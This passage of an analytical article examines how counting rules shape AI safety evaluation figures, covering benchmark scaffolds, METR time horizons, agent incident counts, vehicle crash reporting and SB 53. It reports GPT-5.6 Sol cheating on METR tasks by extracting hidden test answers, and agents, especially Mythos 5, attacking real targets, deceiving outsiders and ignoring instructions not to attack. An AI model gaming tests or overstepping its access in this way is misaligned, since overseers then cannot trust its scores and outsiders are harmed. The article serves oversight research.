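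One ranking in the revised paper comes close to a true reversal. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher pooled safety score than Opus, 89.6 percent against 85.2. But in the 300-question samples Opus scored higher on BBQ (96.3 against 93.7 percent) and TruthfulQA (98.3 against 92.7), and the rates imply that it also scored higher on the refusal test, roughly 88 against 75 percent. Gemini leads overall only because its sycophancy records are gone, while Opus's score still includes sycophancy, the hardest test, without which it would be about 94 percent. Gringras notes that Gemini's figure covers three tests, but a reader who compares the totals would rank the two models in the wrong order.

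### The reliability estimate

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient to test whether a single safety score makes sense. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well the differences between models would hold up with other tests and scaffolds. His first estimate was 0.000, and he concluded in the post that no composite score of these data "achieves non-zero measurement reliability". But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.000 to 0.752, so the data were also compatible with a fairly reliable score.

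The revised estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing records. Five or six models and four tests are too few to estimate the value precisely. Gringras now says, correctly, that he has not shown the reliability to be zero, only that the data don't justify basing a release decision on one composite number.

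### Failed predictions and a conflict of interest

Gringras registered his predictions before collecting the data, so readers can see which ones failed. Of his four predictions about particular tests, only the one that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy held. He expected scaffolds to make models choose "unknown" more often on BBQ's ambiguous questions, but only the multi-agent scaffold clearly did. He expected no effect on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce caused the largest loss in the study there. He expected the critic in the multi-agent scaffold to cause more needless refusals. The post reports that it caused fewer, while the revised paper reports a small increase that could be chance. He also predicted that safety would decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, but only map-reduce caused a large drop.

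Gringras added the sycophancy test in an addendum to the original plan. He had first registered different questions under that name, but realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI and kept them as the control test.

Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Small decisions about prompts or scoring could have unintentionally favoured Opus. Gringras points out that map-reduce still lowers the pooled score when he leaves Opus out, by 5.6 points instead of 7.3. Map-reduce also lowered the pooled score in all 18 combinations of analysis choices in his main specification curve. The sycophancy result does depend on Opus, which accounts for half of the cancellation. Without Opus, the average gain under map-reduce would be about 4.8 points instead of 0.4. A bias towards Opus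 is unlikely to explain why Opus had the largest fall, but Gringras himself asks for a replication using software built with another model.

### The two kinds of BBQ question

The multi-agent scaffold's lower score on BBQ came mostly from more caution, not more bias. Each BBQ question follows a short passage about people from different social groups and offers three answers. In one example, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. The disambiguated version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, which makes the man the correct answer. A model therefore loses points for guessing on ambiguous questions and for avoiding a choice on disambiguated ones.

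Under the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, while accuracy on disambiguated ones fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent, because the models declined to name anyone more often. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras varied how strongly the instructions told a model to check its answers for bias. The strongest version lowered Mistral's BBQ score by 22 points, almost entirely through a 44-point fall on disambiguated questions. Across all six models, the share of "unknown" answers to disambiguated questions rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. The post's heading for this result is that reviewing for bias "makes bias worse", but declining to name anyone is a sign of too much caution rather than prejudice. Map-reduce did make one model, DeepSeek, guess more, and its biased answers to ambiguous questions rose from 2.7 to 28.9 percent.

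### Training against gender bias

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the study of spillover between social biases, used the same two kinds of question. The researchers trained each of three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. They used direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Before and after training, they measured each model's accuracy on 961 other gender questions and on all of BBQ's questions about other groups.

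Pooled accuracy rose in every category for all three models. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the three categories where the researchers report hidden damage.

| Category | Model | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Mistral | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| | Llama | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| | Qwen | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |
| Sexual orientation | Mistral | −0.2 | +33.2 | +15.9 |
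| | Llama | −5.6 | +12.6 | +3.6 |
| | Qwen | −0.2 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Disability | Mistral | +2.2 | +26.7 | +14.5 |
| | Llama | −4.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| | Qwen | +4.2 | +4.9 | +4.6 |

(For Qwen on sexual orientation, the paper prints a fall of 2.1 points on ambiguous questions. Its own pooled and disambiguated figures imply about 0.2, a single question out of 432, which also fits the test result it gives.)

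The table shows declines hidden by the totals, not reversals. Accuracy on disambiguated questions rose in all nine rows. In seven of them, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by a smaller amount, so the total still rose. A reversal was hardly possible, because half of the questions in each category are ambiguous both before and after training. Averaging accuracy on ambiguous questions over all categories would also have hidden the declines, because that average rose by about 3 points in each model.

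Whether pooled accuracy rises or falls also depends on the equal split between the two kinds of question. If 60 percent of the physical appearance questions had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy would have fallen. Mistral's would have fallen if the share had exceeded about 70 percent, and Qwen's if it had exceeded about 78 percent. BBQ uses an equal split to balance the test, not to match what users ask, so the pooled gain does not show that the training would help in practice.

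The evidence is much stronger for physical appearance than for the other two categories. All three models got worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, each by more than chance would plausibly explain. The declines for sexual orientation and disability are statistically significant only in Llama. The researchers ran 27 such comparisons on ambiguous questions, covering nine untargeted categories in each of three models, and neither of those two Llama results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

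The size of Mistral's decline also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. The researchers left those replies out of the denominator, whereas Gringras counted them as failures. Under Gringras's rule, Mistral's fall on ambiguous questions about physical appearance shrinks from 11.0 to 7.6 points, and its tiny fall for sexual orientation becomes a small rise. Llama's fall of 14.3 points stays the same because Llama gave a readable answer to all of those questions.

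It is less clear whether the models became more prejudiced, because the study measured accuracy, which counts picking any person on an ambiguous question as an error, whether or not the choice follows a stereotype. The models may have become more likely to pick someone when a passage mentions appearance, without favouring the stereotyped person. A general tendency to pick someone can't fully explain the results, though, since Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose by 11.6 points.

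The gender content of the training may not be the cause either. Training and testing used questions in the same format from the same benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format. Training a second copy of each model on similar questions with no social content would show how much of the decline comes from the format alone.

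## Time horizons of AI models when cheating is counted differently

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had to decide how to count cheating, a problem similar to counting unreadable answers in the two bias studies, and the choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### The 50 percent time horizon

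METR measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

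A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

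Overseers care about a model's time horizon because the most serious accidents they worry about would take a model a long time to cause. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. METR called the model a low-risk improvement partly because its horizon was only 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes). A model that usually fails at a day's work is unlikely to complete a months-long project on its own.

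Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent success is a low bar and a poor measure of reliability. That is a good objection to handing over a company's software work to a model, but a weaker one when assessing risk, since a model that succeeds at something dangerous half the time is already a problem. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's tasks suggest hours. (The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable requests.) This gap is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the horizon as a forecast. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

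### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

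| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none published |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that it did not consider "any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities.

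Part of the trouble is that METR had few long tasks. As of its expansion in January, the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. Horizons of 71 or 270 hours therefore depend on extending the curve well past most of the data.

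### How the rule changes a success rate and a horizon

Suppose a model makes 100 runs, 50 on one-hour tasks and 50 on 16-hour tasks. It cheats in 20 of the long runs, and the scoring program accepts all 20 results. In the other 80 runs, it solves 40 tasks honestly, 36 short and 4 long.

| | Cheating fails | Cheating discarded | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 36 of 50 (72%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
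| 16-hour tasks | 4 of 50 (8%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| All runs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 50% time horizon | 2.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 12.9 hours |

The first and third rules differ in the numerator. Discarding the cheating runs reduces the denominator instead, and always gives a success rate between the other two (or equal to the higher one, if no honest run failed). It also lowers the share of long tasks from half of the runs to 37.5 percent, which accounts for about 7 of the 10 points by which the pooled rate rises. If long tasks still made up half of the runs, the rate would be about 43 percent.

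The horizons in the last row come from a logistic curve through the two success rates. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR's curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so equal steps on that scale multiply the task length by the same factor. The horizon therefore changes much more than the success rate. From the first rule to the third, the pooled rate rises by half, while the horizon becomes nearly six times as long. If two more of the long runs had succeeded under the third rule, the horizon would have risen from 12.9 to about 21 hours, longer than any task in the example.

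Discarding the cheating runs barely changes the horizon here because 30 honest runs on long tasks remain. If the model had cheated in all 50 long runs, only the one-hour tasks would be left, and they couldn't show where the curve falls below 50 percent. Sol's results had a milder version of this problem. Discarding its cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which probably explains the very wide interval.

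### Which rule answers which question

The rule for cheating determines which category a run falls into: failure, success, or excluded. An agency that collects incident reports makes a similar choice when it defines what counts as one incident. The best rule depends on what the overseer wants to know.

Counting cheating as failure suits an overseer who asks what a model has shown it can do legitimately. The resulting estimate is cautious, because a model that cheated at a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But any undetected cheating counts as a success and makes the estimated time horizon too long. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

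An overseer may instead want to know how the model would do if cheating were impossible. Discarding the runs where it cheated measures this only if the model would otherwise have succeeded on them as often as on the rest. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have failed many of those runs, so discarding them overstates its ability. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. METR did something similar in January when it changed or removed tasks, in some cases because they were easy to pass without doing the work.

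The third rule comes closest to measuring what a model can achieve by any means. An overseer worried about a system escaping its restrictions can't dismiss a successful exploit as a failed task, since finding the exploit is itself a worrying ability. But the 270-hour figure is a poor measure of that ability. Finding the expected answer in hidden source code might take a skilled person an hour, even if the task itself would take a week, and most real projects have no hidden answer to find. The figure mainly reflects how well Sol could defeat METR's scoring. The share of runs with cheating, the kinds of exploit and how often each worked would be more useful here than any horizon. METR describes some exploits in its post but doesn't give the share. It also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

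Under the standard rule, a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a shorter horizon, so it looks less capable and therefore safer to anyone who finds a short horizon reassuring. A later version would have a longer horizon if it hid its cheating better, or if it stopped cheating and solved the tasks honestly. METR treats the cheating as a finding in its own right, alongside Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It sees OpenAI's detection and sharing of such incidents as a good sign, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

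### Sol compared with Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sol's horizon looks shorter than that at 11.3 hours, but much longer at 71 hours or more than 270. The direction of the comparison depends on how cheating is counted. This isn't a reversal in the strict sense, because no pooled rate disagrees with the rates in its strata.

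Only Sol's 11.3-hour figure can be compared directly with other models' figures, because METR's standard procedure re-scores their cheating too. Comparing Sol's 270 hours with Mythos's 16 would apply a different rule to each model. Someone who prefers the third rule would have to re-score Mythos in the same way.

Even the like-for-like comparison doesn't show that Sol is weaker. Its interval of 5 to 40 hours covers most of the interval for Mythos, and the interval for the discarded version, 13 to 11,400 hours, also overlaps with it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 11.3 hours as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is just as imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives it as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement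 is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Two models' time horizons can really differ even when their intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and METR uses the same suite for different models. Comparing Sol and Mythos task by task would remove some of that shared uncertainty, though the result would still depend on how the cheating runs are scored.

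METR instead based its view of Sol's risk on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment seems sensible, though an evaluation meant to be independent relied partly on the developer's own figures.

### Why METR's three figures are better than one

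A company that wants to impress customers would choose the figure of 270 hours, and one that wants to persuade a regulator that its model is still limited would choose 11.3. Either could describe its rule accurately and defend it. Because all three figures are in the same post, anyone who quotes only one can be asked why they left out the others. Readers can also see from the gap between the figures how much the result depends on the rule, which a single figure with a 95 percent interval would not show. The interval for the standard rule stops at 40 hours, far below the other two estimates, because it is calculated with the treatment of cheating held fixed. The press coverage suggests that publishing all three figures worked reasonably well, since The Decoder gave both the lowest and the highest, and Transformer explained all three rules.

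METR had been similarly open when it changed its tasks in January. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days. METR attributed the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and printed the old and new estimates side by side. Tesla, by contrast, left Goodall to work out its original crash rates himself.

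Outsiders still have limited means of checking the post on Sol. It gives no results for individual tasks, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions because of it, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. In August 2026, the update log of its public tracker had no entry for Sol. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

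A larger revision followed on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on models' ability to do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but METR will still need a rule for runs in which a model cheats. Some of the open-ended tasks may give models fewer chances to cheat in the way Sol did. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results, so there was no hidden test suite to extract. The researchers found none of the designs useful.

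## What counts as one incident, and which incidents must be reported

METR had to decide whether a run with cheating was a failure, a success or no data at all. Anyone who counts incidents first has to decide what one incident is. It can be a single act, a whole run, or everything that follows from one mistake.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and an open internet connection. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI listed 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

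### Actions, runs and incidents

These events can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. AISI declared one security incident, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the whole case under one number. Across the 122 runs, there were 0.16 actions per run, and 8.2 percent of runs had at least one action. Either rate can change without the other. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If that agent had given up early, there would have been far fewer actions but still 10 affected runs.

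The totals of 17 and 2 don't show which model was more likely to misbehave. If Mythos 5 had made 110 of the runs and Sol only 7, Sol would have had the higher rate, 0.29 actions per run against 0.15. AISI's report gives the number of runs each model actually made. Since both of Sol's actions came from one run, the other nine affected runs must belong to Mythos 5.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
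|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 (20.9%) | 1 (2.9%) | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 (0.40 per run) | 2 (0.06 per run) | 0 |

Mythos 5's rate is about seven times Sol's in either unit. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left behind. If they had been independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 9 of 43 and 1 of 35 only about 2 percent of the time. Because they weren't, the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure would imply.

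The models may also have had different mixes of runs. AISI used two test networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI's summary doesn't give the number of faulty prompts per model. If Mythos 5 had more of them, that would explain part of the gap, though some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

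A follow-up test removed most of this problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) ran eight models on the same 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 reached the final stage almost nine times as often as Sol, in 60 percent of samples against 7 percent. GPT-6 Astra reached it in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never reached it.

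The number of models with a problem depends on which stage counts as an event. All eight models investigated an outside target, seven sometimes developed an attack, and six sometimes tried to carry one out. Counting only the final stage, the natural choice for measuring attempted harm, gives GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 the same count, zero. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt attacks in an easier setting.

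The rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to about zero for later Anthropic models, but the later models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall comes from that suspicion, so it doesn't show that the later models are safer. Astra's 32 percent has a different weakness, because Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

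### One attack by 700 agents

The choice of unit matters more for the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part. In a log of incidents, the attack is one entry, as is AISI's case. If each agent or run is counted separately, the attack is about 70 times as large as AISI's case.

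The figure of 700 is useful for judging how serious the attack was and how hard it would have been to stop, but much less useful for predicting the next attack. The agents exchanged messages, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions, and 58 percent is not the chance that an agent working alone would do the same. For estimating that chance, the attack is closer to one observation than to 700.

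Incident counts also depend on how hard people look, and a developer that never searched would have none to report. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and on 30 July it reported three incidents of its own. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). By October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI had all disclosed undesired behaviour by agents within a few months, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a steep rise in the summer of 2026, but some of that rise would be there only because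 developers had started searching.

### When the cause is a misconfigured test

In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not why they broke into those systems.

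Suppose an overseer logs each case under one of two headings, "test set-up" or "model behaviour". If all three cases go under "test set-up", the log shows no incidents of model behaviour. Once the testing partner repairs its network, the count under "test set-up" falls to zero too. The problem then appears solved, but the model might do the same thing the next time it has a connection it shouldn't have, perhaps on a customer's network. The choice of categories has moved the cases out of the figure that the overseer would use to judge the model, which is a different problem from a reversal.

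Still, there is a good argument for keeping these cases apart from deliberate attacks. Anthropic says the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that attacks a target it has good reason to think is simulated has done what the test required. To judge whether a model would knowingly harm real people, an overseer needs to know what evidence the model had about whether its target was real, and neither heading records this.

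In AISI's case, researchers have tested both explanations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The set-up was similar for all the models, so most of the difference must come from the model.

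Järviniemi and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the information it had. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even after they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction made a large difference, and AISI acknowledges that its original test didn't include one. A more restrained model would probably have prevented the incident, and a clearer prompt or a closed network might have too.

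With causes like these, there is no correct way to divide an incident by percentage between the model and the test. A more useful log would record, for every case, whether a properly configured test would have prevented the harm and whether other models behave the same way in the same set-up. AISI (2026) similarly treats alignment failures as a contributing cause alongside weak test security in its October account. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that its target is simulated.

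The replays concern AISI's incident, and their results may not apply to the three breaches. Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate the breaches independently. The word "misconfiguration" is poor evidence that the company wanted to protect its model's record, because Anthropic found and disclosed the breaches itself. After analyzing AISI's case, Anthropic said that the failures "speak to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings".

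### What NHTSA stopped collecting

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order that requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, or Level 2 driver assistance, which a person must supervise. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. Companies may have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

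Under the earlier rules, any injury or property damage made a crash of an automated driving system reportable, as Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, narrows this in several ways:

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving: death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Reportable | Reportable |
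| Automated driving: damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Automated driving: damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Reportable | Reportable |
| Level 2: towed vehicle, with none of the other serious outcomes | Reportable | Not reportable |

A minor injury that doesn't require a hospital visit also no longer makes a crash reportable by itself. The change to towed vehicles could matter a good deal for Level 2 systems, because airbags don't deploy in many crashes that leave a car undrivable. The law firm Sidley says in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment "significantly eases" some of the duties.

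The new rule for minor crashes changes the mix of reported crashes as well as their number. Suppose companies reported 200 crashes of automated driving systems under the old rule. In 80, the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. In the other 120, another vehicle hit it, and 70 of those did no more than $1,000 of damage and had no serious outcome. The new rule leaves out those 70, so the same driving would produce 130 reports, 35 percent fewer. The share in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved would rise from 40 to 62 percent. A reader could conclude that the cars had become safer, or that they had become worse at avoiding obstacles.

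Other changes affect the count without affecting which crashes qualify. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's data page, explains that when several companies are involved in the same crash, they no longer all have to report it unless they have different information. This reduces the number of reports but not the number of crashes. The page's charts for automated driving used to include crashes of vehicles equipped with an automated driving system. They now classify crashes by the system that was engaged and leave out reports where that is unknown.

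The total should therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive as before. Readers can't tell from the published totals how much of any fall comes from the rule, because NHTSA keeps the earlier reports in a separate archive and doesn't adjust them to the new definition. The change also affects the companies' own figures. When Waymo (2025) updated its safety data in September 2025, it had to combine a file from before the amendment with one from after it.

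### What the insurers' institute had to remove

A reporting threshold can greatly change how many crashes are counted. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed the reports that Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and other companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, and also dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had happened. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

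If NHTSA had collected reports only of crashes of that kind, the count would have been 78 percent lower with no change in driving. The 2025 amendment is much less restrictive and still requires reports of many minor crashes. IIHS gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot, which was reportable under the old rule. Read literally, the amended order still seems to cover that scrape if it happens on a public road and causes damage, because no other vehicle was involved.

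The $1,000 threshold brings the order closer to the rules for human drivers, who must generally report crashes above a similar amount, depending on the state. But the same bump costs more to repair on a car with expensive sensors. People also leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies risk penalties for omitting one. Companies therefore report a larger share of their crashes than ordinary drivers do, even under the same written threshold.

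A larger weakness is that companies don't have to report mileage or whether a person was driving. Of the crashes that people would probably report, IIHS attributed 89 to Waymo, 50 to Cruise and 10 to Zoox. These totals are as hard to compare as 17 actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

As with AI incidents, companies that monitor more closely can appear less safe. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The agency designed the order to find defects quickly, and a single report can be enough to start an investigation. But the totals are misleading when people use them to measure safety.

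### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
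- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

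The fourth kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 probably fall outside this definition. AISI found no real-world harm from its case, and the person Mythos 5 tried to deceive was an outside software developer, not someone at Anthropic. Anthropic's three breaches don't seem to have injured anyone either. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the fourth heading if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and doing so showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The AI developer is the first to judge this, and it may never consider the question if it has already classified the case as misconfigured testing.

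From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report could show zero incidents for a year in which several developers disclosed that their agents had attacked real targets. That count would be accurate under the law's definition, but it would mislead anyone who took "critical safety incident" in its ordinary sense.

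To make trends readable, the Office would have to publish its unit of count along with the total, and give the number of agents, runs and victims in each incident, so that an attack by 700 agents doesn't look the same as an attack by one. It should also give the date each incident happened and the date it was discovered, because a thorough search of old records can otherwise look like a sudden rise in incidents.

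The Office also needs a measure of exposure to use as a denominator. The law requires each incident report to include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, none of which measures exposure. For the incidents described above, the number of agent runs with live internet access would be a good denominator. Even the number of developers and models covered would help, since the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and more models will probably pass that threshold each year.

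The definitions of the models and developers covered may also change, because the law requires another state agency to recommend updates every year. After any change, the Office should recount at least one earlier year under the new definition. It should also publish both the number of reports it received and the number it reviewed. It must review all reports from developers but may choose which reports from the public to review, so its workload can affect the published count.

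A high threshold leaves few events to count. Suppose the total rose from two incidents in one year to five in the next. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, seven incidents would split at least that unevenly between the two years about 45 percent of the time. Breaking such small numbers down by cause or type of model would make them less stable, and with so few large developers, it could also reveal which company was involved.

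A lower threshold would give larger counts, but it would also include AI incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside. If the legislature allowed it, the Office could also collect minor incidents and label every incident by severity. Overseers could then apply whichever threshold suited their question, as IIHS did with the old crash reports. They can't do this for the minor crashes that companies stopped reporting in June 2025.

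## What a reporter gains by choosing the breakdown after seeing the data

When NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in 2025, it set the new crash categories before the crashes happened. A reporter who sets categories afterwards can see how each choice would change the figures, and can reverse almost any comparison by choosing the right ones.

### Labels that track the outcome

In this invented example, system A handles 60 of 100 cases safely and system B handles 40 of 100. The developer of B then reads the transcripts and labels each case "ordinary" or "complicated".

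| Cases handled safely | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 of 62 (96.8%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Complicated | 0 of 38 (0%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| All cases | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

B now leads in both strata, which is a full reversal, and every count in the table is correct. But the label nearly duplicates the outcome, since 99 of the 100 safe cases are ordinary and 97 of the 100 unsafe ones are complicated.

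If the label had matched the outcome perfectly, both systems would have scored 100 percent on ordinary cases and zero on complicated ones. A's lead would have shown up only as a larger number of ordinary cases, 60 against B's 40. The four exceptions therefore determine which system is ahead in each stratum. Two exceptions would have been enough to put B ahead in both, with one of A's failures labeled ordinary and one of B's successes labeled complicated. The same method works on any two systems, as long as the better one failed at least twice and the worse one succeeded at least twice.

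A standardised rate doesn't help here. If ordinary cases make up 51 percent of the total for both systems, A scores 49.4 percent and B scores 50.5 percent. Standardising removes differences in the mix of cases, and nearly all of A's advantage in this table comes from those differences.

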